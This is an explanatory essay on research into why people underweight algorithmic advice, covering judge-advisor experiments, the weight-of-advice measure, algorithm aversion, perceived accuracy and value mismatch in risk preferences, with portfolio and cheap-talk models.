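# Why people discount machine advice when they think the machine's values differ from theirs

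## How researchers measure whether people take advice

Software now recommends investments, medical treatments, insurance plans and job candidates, but often a person still makes the final decision and can adopt the recommendation, ignore it, or settle somewhere in between. Psychologists have long studied how people use advice from other people, and one of their most consistent findings is that people move towards good advice less than they should. Doing the same with machine advice can lead to worse decisions. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

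Researchers disagree about why people discount machine advice, and in particular about whether someone who ignores a machine doubts its facts or its priorities. The experiments on this question share a vocabulary, mostly taken from research on advice between people. Researchers use "algorithm" loosely. Dietvorst and colleagues apply it to any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting, and others include chatbots. In several well-known experiments, the "algorithm" only averaged other people's guesses.

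### The judge-advisor design

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from a procedure that researchers trace to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley, who called it the judge-advisor system. The judge is the person who makes the final decision. The advisor, human or machine, supplies an estimate or a recommendation.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version of this experiment. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They didn't know there would be a second round until they had finished. In that round, a computer showed them each question again, with their own earlier answer beside that of an advisor identified only by a letter, and they gave a final answer. In Yaniv's sample question, the student's earlier answer is 1905 and advisor K's is 1830. For each question, the computer drew the advisor's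 answer at random from 50 estimates that earlier participants had given. The students weren't shown the correct dates during the experiment. They earned a small bonus for each final answer with a smaller than average error, so they had a reason to use the advice well.

The first answer is what makes the design useful. Without it, a researcher who sees a judge agree with an advisor cannot tell whether the advice changed anything. With it, the researcher can calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far the judge moved as a share of the distance to the advice:

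weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge first guesses 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 110. The judge has moved 10 of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.25. This means the final answer is 25% advice and 75% first guess (0.25 × 140 + 0.75 × 100 = 110). A judge who stays at 100 has a weight of 0, and one who switches to 140 has a weight of 1.

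### Egocentric discounting and the benchmark of one half

Yaniv's students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. They had no good reason to favour their own first answers, which missed by 56 years on average, while the advisors' answers missed by about 50. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) used the term *egocentric discounting* for people's tendency to give their own first answer more weight than equally good advice. Average weights between 0.2 and 0.35 are common in the literature, and pooled estimates are slightly higher.

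The usual standard of comparison is 0.5, which means splitting the difference. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions about combining opinions*, explain why with a property they call bracketing. Two estimates bracket the truth when one is too high and the other too low. The canal in Yaniv's sample question opened in 1869, so the answers 1905 and 1830 bracket the truth. They miss by 36 and 39 years, while their midpoint misses by a year and a half. If both answers had been too late, say 1905 and 1885, the midpoint would have missed by 26 years, which is the average of the two errors. The midpoint's error is therefore never larger than the average of the two people's errors, and it is smaller whenever their estimates bracket the truth.

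This argument supports 0.5 only when judge and advisor are about equally accurate. If their errors are independent and neither leans high or low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

best weight = judge's error variance ÷ (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

When the judge's and the advisor's errors have equal variance, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If the advisor's typical error is half the judge's, its variance is a quarter as large and the best weight is 0.8. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used advice that averaged the guesses of 314 people and set the benchmark at 1, meaning that a judge should drop the first guess altogether. A study that compares a weight of 0.4 on a highly accurate machine's advice with a benchmark of 0.5 therefore understates how much good advice its participants ignored.

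When the advice comes from peers, giving it too little weight adds only a little error. Yaniv later calculated from the true dates that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. If every student had given the advice 0.17 more weight, errors would have shrunk by only another 3 to 6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from the partial adjustment the students had already made. Underweighting advice does more harm as the advisor becomes more accurate. If the advice is exactly right, a judge who moves 27% of the way towards it keeps 73% of the original error.

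Yaniv argues that judges discount advice because they know their own reasons but cannot see the advisor's. One of his findings fits this explanation. Students who knew more history, and so presumably had more reasons for their estimates, gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for those who knew less. But the explanation is probably incomplete. In the experiment reported in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, people often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate but averaged when they combined two other people's estimates, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy. The researchers tested two leading accounts, unequal access to reasons and an inflated view of oneself, and concluded that neither adequately explained the result.

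### Where the measure breaks down

When the advice equals the first answer, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers have to drop these trials, although a judge may well become more confident when a machine confirms a guess. Advice close to the first answer also causes problems, because a small shift then produces a large weight. A judge who moves from 100 to 101 has a weight of 0.5 if the advice was 102, but 0.025 if it was 140. *Effects of Distance between Initial Estimates and Advice on Advice Utilization* reports that people often keep their first answer when the advice is near it, and that they can use advice they give zero weight by treating it as a sign that they were right.

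Advice far from a judge's own estimate can also get less weight. Among Yaniv's better-informed students, the weight fell from 0.33 for nearby advice to 0.17 for distant advice. This complicates comparisons between advisors. An advisor with unusual priorities will tend to recommend unusual things, and judges may discount those recommendations because they are far from their own estimates, whatever they think of the advisor.

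Some judges overshoot the advice or move away from it, which produces weights above 1 or below 0. In Yaniv's first study this happened in fewer than 5% of cases. Logg and colleagues, following common practice, reset such values to 1 or 0. The reset is harmless when the cases are rare, but it gives a judge who moves away from a machine's advice the same weight of 0 as one who ignores it.

Average weights can hide differences in how people respond to advice. Only 20% of the individual weights in Yaniv's first study fell in the middle of the range, around one half, while 58% were low and 22% were high. Himmelstein (2022), building on a point that Soll and Larrick made in 2009, describes three clusters: judges who decline the advice (weight 0), judges who adopt it (weight 1) and judges who compromise. An average of 0.25 could come from four people who each move a quarter of the way towards the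 advice, or from three who ignore it and one who adopts it. Himmelstein's model therefore estimates separate probabilities of declining and adopting, and a typical weight for those who compromise. The distinction matters for explaining why people discount machine advice, because the reasons for refusing it outright may differ from the reasons for giving it less weight.

The formula also works only for numerical estimates. When people choose between options, such as granting or refusing bail, there is no distance to divide by, so researchers typically count how often people switch to the recommended option.

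### Aversion and appreciation

To show that people discount advice because it comes from a machine, an experimenter needs a second group that receives the same advice from a person. A low weight on the machine's advice isn't enough to show that people dislike machines. Yaniv describes a 1995 forecasting study by Lim and O'Connor in which judges gave their own forecast about twice the weight of a statistical one, so the statistical forecast got roughly a third of the total weight. People give about the same weight to advice from one another.

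*Algorithm aversion* means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm than one would give the same or worse advice from a person. Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term for forecasters who choose a human over a more accurate formula. Later writers have used it more loosely. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) find it applied to three situations: the algorithm generally outperforms people, nobody knows which is better, or people generally outperform the algorithm. Preferring a human is plainly a mistake about accuracy only in the first situation, and even there they allow that someone may have a good reason to want a human in the particular case.

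*Algorithm appreciation* is the reverse tendency, to use the same advice more when it is said to come from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those who believed the advice came from other people gave it a weight of 0.30, compared with 0.45 for those who believed it came from an algorithm.

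The same result can show both appreciation and discounting of an algorithm, depending on the comparison. In the experiment with the 314 guesses, participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and a single random person 0.24, so they favoured the algorithm. But the weights should have been 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person, so participants underweighted the algorithm by 0.66 and the person by 0.26.

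### Trust, choice, reliance and delegation

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from researchers measuring different things under similar names.

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and notes that both competence and shared values can foster it. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on advice, and weight of advice is a measure of it. The two can differ, since people sometimes follow a system they have reservations about. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the opposite danger, that someone may put great trust in a system that agrees with them without ever assessing its advice.

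Some studies measure which advisor people choose rather than how much weight they give to advice. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants forecast how well business students had done, then choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus for all ten remaining rounds. Participants could not combine the two, and the only alternative to the model was their own judgement. When Logg and colleagues adapted one of Dietvorst's tasks, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. Some of the apparent aversion to algorithms in such studies is therefore attachment to one's own judgement.

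Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's preference for human or algorithmic advisors does not predict whether or how they use the advice. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* analyses a randomised trial of algorithmic advice on prescription drug insurance. In that trial, the consumers whom the researchers expected to respond most to the advice were less likely to ask for it.

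Harvey and De Baets (2024), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, traced a contradiction in the literature to how studies measured preference. When people forecast from a list of cues, they preferred algorithms until they received feedback on outcomes, and then preferred human judgement. Studies in which people extended a time series found the opposite. The cue studies had asked people to choose between human and algorithmic forecasts, while the time-series studies had measured advice taking. When Harvey and De Baets used a choice measure for time series too, the difference disappeared.

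Delegation goes further than reliance because the machine acts without the person deciding each case. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) separates systems that only advise from systems that act alone, and mentions an intermediate kind that acts unless a human overseer stops it. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. People might reasonably take advice from a system they would never delegate to, so results from one arrangement may not hold for another.

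Laboratory results also do not necessarily transfer to workplaces. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and found two distinct streams, laboratory experiments and observational studies in organisations. The weights quoted above all come from experiments, mostly with strangers and small stakes.

### Risk preference, and what a low weight leaves open

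In the Suez Canal task, the judge and advisor both want the right date, but in many real decisions they want different things. For example, a person might choose between a sure $40 and a coin toss that pays $100 for heads and nothing for tails. The toss is worth $50 on average, so someone who takes the $40 gives up $10 of expected gain to avoid the uncertainty. How much a person would give up in this way is called their *risk preference*. Someone else might refuse any sure sum below $50, and a keen gambler might hold out for $60, even if they all agree that the coin is fair.

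A machine might recommend the toss because its average payout is higher. A person can believe everything the machine reports about the coin and still take the $40. This is a *value mismatch*, a difference in how the judge and advisor rank outcomes rather than in what they believe will happen. The mismatch is actual if it exists and perceived if the judge believes it exists, and either can occur without the other. Advice can also affect both beliefs and values, as in the drug insurance trial, where the recommendations changed what consumers believed about the plans and how they valued the plans' features.

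People discount advice even about canal dates, where values hardly matter, so a value mismatch cannot cause all discounting, though it could add to it. The judge who moved from 100 to 110 on hearing 140 gave the advice a weight of 0.25, but the weight would be the same whatever the judge's reason. The judge may have thought the machine was likely to be wrong, or may have thought it competent but believed it weighed risks or moral costs differently, as an investor might believe of a program that keeps recommending more shares. The judge may also have objected to taking advice from a machine at all, or feared being blamed for a bad outcome, without any view about the machine's accuracy or priorities.

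## The view that people doubt the machine's accuracy

The simplest explanation for a low weight is that the judge wants only the right answer and doubts that the machine's advice will help. The formula for the best weight gives 0.25 for someone who believes the machine's error variance is three times their own, meaning a typical error about 1.7 times as large. Every weight between 0 and 1 is right for some belief about relative accuracy, so a judge who nearly ignores an excellent machine may be reasoning well but underestimating its accuracy.

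However much or little weight people give the machine's advice, that weight alone could not count against this view. Researchers therefore have to ask people how accurate they think the machine is, or change that belief and see whether people's reliance on the machine changes too.

### Losing confidence in a machine that errs

In five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues had people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster (themselves in four studies, someone else in the other). Before betting, some people saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw the human's, some saw both and some saw neither. The model was more accurate in every study. The human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's in predicting business students' success, and 90 to 97% more in ranking US states by airline passengers.

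In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it. The 741 people who watched both the model and the human were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. Watching the human make larger mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

Their confidence ratings followed a similar pattern. In the first study, people who hadn't seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at just over 3 out of 5, compared with about 2.5 among those who had. Confidence in the human fell significantly in only one of the four studies. The drop in confidence in the model statistically explained part of the drop in bets on it, as the accuracy view predicts.

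It is less obvious why a machine's mistakes should count for more than a person's. Before seeing any forecasts, people in one of the airline studies expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model got 6 right and they got 2. Such high expectations of the model left a lot of room for disappointment. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this has a reason to forgive a person's error but not a machine's, since a fixed formula will keep making the same kind of mistake. In the business-student studies, however, the paid rounds came without feedback, so the human forecasters had little to learn from.

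A later experiment found the same uneven penalty with advice instead of bets. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked people to estimate how many people were in a photograph, and attributed identical advice to either an algorithm or the average guess of 5,000 people. Half the advice was correct and half was double the true number. Bad advice lowered the weight participants gave to advice by 11 percentage points when it was attributed to the crowd, and by more than 14 when it was attributed to the algorithm. Participants still gave the algorithm more weight overall, especially on harder pictures, where they had less reason to trust their own count.

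### Reliance before any mistakes

If people discount machines because they doubt their accuracy, they should rely on a machine they think is accurate. Logg and colleagues found that lay people do. Besides the weight-guessing task, they asked people to forecast the chart positions of songs. People gave the advice a weight of 0.37 when it was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.21 when it was labelled as human. When people predicted how attractive one stranger would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, who on average wrongly predicted that people would favour the human advice.

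The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had no information about past performance, and Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or had no preference. Both results are consistent with people starting with a good opinion of algorithms and lowering it sharply after seeing one fail.

Experts behaved differently from lay people when Logg and colleagues gave the same four estimation and forecasting tasks to 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals heavily discounted all advice, whether from people or an algorithm, and when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the lay group's. On the accuracy view, they discounted the advice because they overrated their own knowledge. This is plausible, but the groups also differed in other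 ways (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for example), and because the professionals discounted human advice too, the result is weak evidence about machines in particular.

### Perceived quality and actual quality

The broadest evidence covers advice in general. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 people, who moved 39% of the way towards the advice on average. They moved 48% of the way when experimenters described the advisor in a way that suggested high quality, such as an expert or the average of many people. They moved 37% when the description was neutral and 32% when it suggested low quality, such as a novice. The age, sex and culture of the person receiving the advice made no detectable difference.

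Bailey and colleagues conclude that perceived accuracy predicts advice taking and actual accuracy does not. The claim about perceived accuracy is well supported, but the claim about actual accuracy is weaker, because they could code actual accuracy for only 35% of the results and left it out of the analysis that compared the predictors with one another. When they tested actual accuracy alone, it did predict how much advice people took.

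Even so, the pattern gives the accuracy view considerable support. People rely more on advisors with better reputations, which would explain why they ignore good machines that they believe to be bad. But a judge who hears that an advisor is an expert may also assume that the advisor is honest or wants what the judge wants. Few of the studies measured an advisor's trustworthiness or similarity to the judge, so Bailey and colleagues could not separate the effects of these from the effect of competence. The effect of reputation is also modest. The best-described advisors got 16 percentage points more weight than the worst, but this was still slightly less than half of the total, and a judge who believed they were superior should have given them more.

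### Preferring a chance of perfection

People might also judge accuracy by a different standard from the one researchers use. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue from nine studies with 4,820 participants that each unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the step from a perfect forecast to an error of two feels larger than the step from an error of ten to an error of twelve.

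This makes people favour erratic forecasters. Suppose the displeasure a miss causes equals the square root of its size. An algorithm that is always off by 4 causes a displeasure of 2 each time. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half causes an average displeasure of about 1.6. The person therefore picks the human, even though the human's average error is larger, at 5. Squared error, the measure behind the formula for the best weight, averages 50 for the human and 16 for the algorithm, so someone who judged by it would rate the human about three times as bad.

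Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, describes one of the experiments, in which participants paid more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In another, Dietvorst and Bharti made the outcome harder to predict. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, but people became more likely to back their own predictions as uncertainty rose. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

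This account fits the earlier airline data poorly, because people in every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction, yet seeing it err still made them less willing to use it. The wish for perfection may explain some refusals, particularly in very uncertain tasks, but it cannot fully explain why people abandon a machine after a mistake.

The square-root example also fits the accuracy view poorly, because the person in it agrees with the algorithm's designer about how large the errors will be but disagrees about which errors matter. Designers commonly build forecasting models to avoid large errors, while this person would accept some large errors for a chance of a perfect forecast. This is a value mismatch, though over forecasting errors rather than money or moral costs. In later research by Dietvorst, also described by Chicago Booth, people who had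 learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal stuck with human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better.

### Capability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, covers 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. In its account, people prefer AI when it seems more capable than a human and the task doesn't seem to call for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer the human.

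Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions, but diagnosing skin cancer may not. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who want a human doctor even when the AI is more accurate, because they feel that a medical decision requires understanding their particular circumstances. The accuracy view can explain part of this. A system may be right about most patients and wrong about an unusual one, so patients who believe they are unusual are doubting its accuracy in their own case. But Lu describes the wish for personal treatment as a psychological need to be recognised as an individual, which better diagnoses alone would not satisfy.

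The meta-analysis cannot show which reading is right. MIT Sloan explains that coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task needed personalisation. The ratings therefore show which kinds of task provoke resistance, but not what the participants who resisted were thinking. In *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 effects, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) also find that capability influences acceptance of AI, as do other features such as the AI's role and how human it seems.

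### Telling people how accurate the machine is

If mistaken beliefs about accuracy cause the discounting, correcting them should reduce it. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested this with 377 US residents. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is the source of the information a person receives, here an AI system.) Each participant looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that the person was over 21. The participant then saw the AI's assessment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise the answer. Half the participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, that it was more accurate than most people, and how often it was right about each age group. The rest learned nothing about its reliability.

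The participants' first answers fell on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI. Revising their answers raised the participants' accuracy to 66%. They left 79% of their answers unchanged, often because the AI already agreed with them. The information about accuracy made almost no difference to how they revised.

The AI's known error rates can be used to calculate how much its advice should have changed participants' answers. It labeled 82.5% of people who were over 21 as "over 21", along with 30% of those who were not. If its mistakes were unrelated to the participant's, an "over 21" label should multiply the participant's odds that the person is over 21 by 2.75. A participant who starts at 45% should then rise to about 69%, but those who started between 40 and 50% rose by only about 8 points. Participants who were nearly certain that the person was not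 over 21 moved too far when the AI disagreed. Those who started at 10% or below had an average first answer of 2.5% and rose to 32%, while the same calculation would take someone at 2.5% to less than 7%.

Unsure participants used the AI's advice too little, which fits what Kovach and colleagues call automation neglect, giving a machine's information less weight than one's own. But a uniformly low opinion of the AI would not also explain why confident participants used the advice too much, unless they knew that their extreme answers were unreliable. The benchmark is also rough. The AI and the participant judged the same photograph and probably made some of the same mistakes, which would make the ideal revision smaller.

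The informed group also didn't fully absorb the information. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, they said 68% on average, and the uninformed group said 67%. The informed group did have a more accurate idea of how far to trust "over 21" recommendations, but this didn't noticeably change how they used those recommendations. An accuracy theorist can fairly reply that people who hear a figure do not necessarily believe it. The experiment also cannot show whether people would have neglected human advice just as much, because nobody received the same recommendations from a person.

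### Discounting at equal accuracy

The accuracy view has a harder time explaining why people avoid the machine when their own stated beliefs give them no reason to. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people used an imperfect algorithm more if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. If people wanted control only to correct the algorithm's errors, they should have preferred being able to make larger adjustments. Control may still increase use partly by changing beliefs, since people who had it were also more likely to think the algorithm superior.

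Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) ran three experiments, reported in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, in which 841 people chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic decisions. The decision-makers offered different amounts of control and benefit. The researchers found little sign of a general aversion to algorithms, but participants cared about keeping control as well as getting better results. They also warn that some earlier studies gave participants less information about the algorithm's accuracy than about the human's, which makes doubt about the algorithm's competence look like dislike of machines.

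The 2015 experiments avoid that problem to some extent, because Dietvorst and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each forecaster. Most of those who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. Seeing the model make mistakes also reduced bets on it by more than the fall in confidence could explain. The five-point scale may have missed small differences in confidence, and some of these people may have been attached to their own judgement. But if they did think the two were equally accurate, accuracy doesn't explain why they preferred the human. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that they had not uncovered the other causes of the aversion.

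## The view that people think the machine wants something different

A recommendation to buy shares or have an operation combines a forecast of what will happen with a ranking of the possible outcomes. A person can accept the forecast but reject the ranking, and on the value-mismatch view, many people who discount a machine's recommendations do this.

### A forecast and a ranking in one number

Investment advice shows the split clearly, because finance has a standard formula for how much of one's savings to hold in stocks, with the rest in a safe asset:

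best share in stocks = expected excess return ÷ (γ × variance)

The excess return is how much more stocks return than the safe asset. The variance measures how widely stock returns swing around their average, and a value of 0.04 corresponds to a typical yearly swing of 20 percentage points. γ (gamma) is the investor's risk aversion. In the model behind the formula, someone who held only stocks would give up 10 percentage points of yearly return to be rid of the risk if their γ were 5, but only 4 points if it were 2. One person can know more than another about the return and the variance, because these are facts about the world, but nobody can know more about what someone else's γ ought to be, or at least not in the same way.

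A judge with a γ of 5 who expects an excess return of 4% holds 20% in stocks, since 0.04 ÷ (5 × 0.04) = 0.20. An advisor with a γ of 2 who expects 6% recommends 75%. If the judge knows the advisor's γ, the judge can work out the 6% forecast from the recommendation. If the judge then adopts that forecast in full, the judge's best share rises to 30%. The judge has moved 10 points out of a possible 55, which is a weight of advice of 0.18. That is lower than the average among Yaniv's students, even though the judge has accepted everything the advisor knows. If the advisor had the same forecast but a γ of 5, the recommendation would have been 30% and the judge would have followed it completely, for a weight of 1.

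Doubts about accuracy add to this effect. A judge who moved only halfway to the advisor's forecast would expect 5%, hold 25% and show a weight of 0.09. An experimenter who saw only that weight could easily attribute the whole discount to distrust of the forecast.

The judge can even move away from the advice while fully believing the advisor's forecast. If the advisor with a γ of 2 expects 3%, it recommends 37.5%. The judge had expected 4%, so the right response to the lower forecast is to cut the holding from 20% to 15%. The weight of advice is then about −0.29. Resetting negative weights to 0, as is usual, would hide this.

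The benchmarks of 0.5 and 1 therefore assume that the judge and the advisor would choose the same thing if they agreed on the facts. If they would choose differently, giving the advice a low weight can be correct, and raising that weight would make the judge worse off by the judge's own standards.

### When the judge cannot decode the advice

The judge in the example knew the advisor's γ, but few users of an investment program know anything comparable about it. Without that knowledge, a recommendation of 75% fits many different forecasts. The table shows three of them and what the same judge should do after fully adopting each one.

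| Advisor's γ | Forecast that produces "75%" | Judge's best share | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 15% | −0.09 |
| 2 | 6% | 30% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 15% | 75% | 1 |

Depending on how bold the advisor is, the same advice could be a reason to put three quarters of one's savings in stocks or to sell some. A judge who finds a 15% forecast hard to believe will be inclined to think the advisor is bold, so an unusual recommendation is some evidence that the advisor's values differ from the judge's.

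Misjudging the advisor's risk tolerance can lead a judge to hold too much or too little. A judge who takes the bold advisor for a cautious one reads the 75% recommendation as a forecast of 15% and holds far too much. The opposite mistake is to see a mismatch where none exists. If an advisor with a γ of 5 expects 6% and recommends 30%, a judge with the same γ should follow the recommendation. A judge who wrongly believes the advisor's γ is 2 will read it as a forecast of 2.4% and cut the holding to 12%, even though the advisor's information was a reason to raise it.

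Huang and Ouyang, in *Soft Information, Hard Decisions*, build a model around a related problem. Their AI advisor has no conflict of interest and knows the market perfectly, but it is unsure what the investor wants. Investors come in two types, one suited to an equity target and the other to a fixed-income target, and investors are themselves unsure which type they are. The advisor recommends an average of the two targets, weighted by its own estimate of the investor's type. If the investor puts the probability of being the equity type at p and the advisor puts it at q, the investor must correct the recommendation, and the loss that remains after the best possible correction is

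(p − q)² ÷ (q² + (1 − q)²)

The loss is zero when the two estimates match. For an investor who sees a 20% chance of being the equity type, the corrected advice still removes about three quarters of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about the best action if the advisor's estimate is 50%, but less than a quarter if it is 80%. The investor in this model loses information despite knowing the advisor's estimate, because the recommendation combines two unknown targets into one number.

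Huang and Ouyang offer this friction as the reason automated investment advisors hold less than 2% of the money under professional management worldwide. That is a lot to attribute to one friction, and their test involved no human investors. Language models played both investor and advisor, using 500 investor profiles from a US household survey. The simulated investors' choices were 83.5% accurate when the advisor saw only the last question and answer, 88.3% when it saw the whole conversation, and 89.8% when it had a full questionnaire about the investor's preferences. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 85.4% during the conversation, before any recommendation, as the investors worked out what they wanted. The recommendation itself added 1.6 points.

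Watching a machine make many recommendations does not always reveal its preferences. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an AI that recommends one option from each menu and may misread the menu. Even when its recommendations are consistent with a single set of preferences, an observer may be able to identify only part of that set.

### Why a risk-neutral machine would differ from most users

A system built to maximise the average payoff is risk neutral, meaning that it gives up no expected gain to avoid uncertainty. Most people are not risk neutral. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews the evidence, including a 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury in which people made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. In the fifth choice, the safer lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60 with equal chances, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The riskier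 one was worth about 18 cents more on average, so a risk-neutral person would switch to it at that point. Depending on the condition, 56 to 81% of participants were risk averse and stayed with the safer lottery for longer, while 13 to 29% were risk neutral and 6 to 15% sought risk. The experimenters stated the odds, so the majority's caution did not come from disagreement about them.

People are also cautious outside the laboratory, when the stakes are larger. Binswanger offered farmers in India lotteries that sometimes paid more than a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were somewhat risk averse, and they became more so as the stakes rose.

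In the portfolio formula, the recommended share grows without limit as γ approaches zero. A risk-neutral program that can only recommend shares between 0 and 100% will therefore recommend 100% whenever it forecasts that stocks will beat the safe asset, whether by 1% or by 15%. A cautious judge could learn almost nothing from this advice, however good the forecast was. Actual systems need not be this extreme, but according to *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), two general-purpose models can produce materially different portfolio advice from identical information.

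The obvious remedy is to match the machine's values to the user's. Clatterbuck and her co-authors discuss this for AI agents, which carry out complex actions with little supervision. When an agent represents the user, for instance by sending emails and arranging meetings, they find it most plausible that it should copy the user's attitude to risk, since it would otherwise misrepresent the user. They are less sure about agents used as tools to get a result. A saver who picks the safe investment every time will very probably retire with much less money, so an agent that follows the saver's caution about each investment may undermine the secure retirement the saver wants. Few people would want a self-driving car to copy the habits of a reckless owner.

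This reflects a disagreement about what risk aversion is. Some see it as a strategy, possibly a bad one, for getting things people value. Others think people mind the risk itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a financial advisor who stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on an extremely risky bet and wins. If the client was cautious only in order to have money, the client has lost nothing. If the client minds the savings being put at risk, the bet was bad for the client even though it paid off.

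This affects how to judge the discounting. The investor who hears 75% and moves only to 30% differs from the advisor on either account. But if the investor's caution serves their own long-term aims poorly, the bolder recommendation may be the better guide. The difference would then explain why the investor gave the advice little weight, without justifying that choice.

### Advice that anticipates the judge's response

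All the advisors so far have honestly recommended what they would choose or what they thought the user wanted. But a salesperson who earns commission on stock funds has a reason to recommend more stocks than is good for the client. A client who knows this will discount the advice. The salesperson, expecting that, will exaggerate further, and the client may learn nothing from the recommendation.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much information an advisor can convey to a judge when the two want different things. In the simplest version of the model, the best action for the judge is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the advisor knows it. The advisor wants the judge's action to be higher than that number by a fixed amount b, the bias. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the judge's action and their own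 ideal. Economists call this cheap talk because the messages don't directly affect either loss and the judge cannot check them.

The advisor cannot credibly report the exact number. If the judge believed exact reports, the advisor would add b to every one of them. But the advisor can credibly say which of a few broad ranges the number lies in, because claiming a higher range would usually push the judge's action too far, even for the advisor. For this to work, an advisor whose number falls exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the actions that the two messages would produce. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows that each range must then be longer than the one below it by 4b. With N ranges, these extra lengths add up to 2N(N−1)b, and they have to fit between 0 and 1 with some room left for the first range.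 The number of distinguishable messages is therefore the largest N for which

2N(N−1)b < 1

Suppose the number is the client's best share in stocks. If the salesperson wants every client to hold 5 points too much, b is 0.05 and the salesperson can convey only three distinct messages, "below 13%", "13 to 47%" and "above 47%". The client's best response is to hold the midpoint of the range, which is about 7%, 30% or 73%. At a bias of 10 points there are only two messages, divided at 30%. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through this example. At 25 points or more, no message is informative, and the client should ignore the salesperson even though the salesperson knows the exact answer. Both lose by this because, as Wolitzky points out, the advisor in this version of the model also prefers more informative communication.

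These are the best cases, because the model always has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone) in which the judge ignores everything the advisor says. The model also leaves out the first estimate that the judge has in a judge-advisor experiment. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) adds that estimate to the model and finds that the judge's own information can make the advisor's messages less informative.

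A judge can recover the forecast behind an honest machine's advice, even if the machine has different tastes, when its rule is fixed and public. The advisor with a γ of 2 applied the same formula whoever was asking and did not adjust for how the judge would respond. The judge could therefore recover the 6% forecast exactly, although the two disagreed by 45 points about what to do with it. Cheap talk loses information at much smaller disagreements because the advisor chooses each message with the judge's reaction in mind and cannot commit to a rule in advance. A program's fixed and public rule is in effect that commitment, so someone who treats the program like a salesperson ignores advice they could have decoded.

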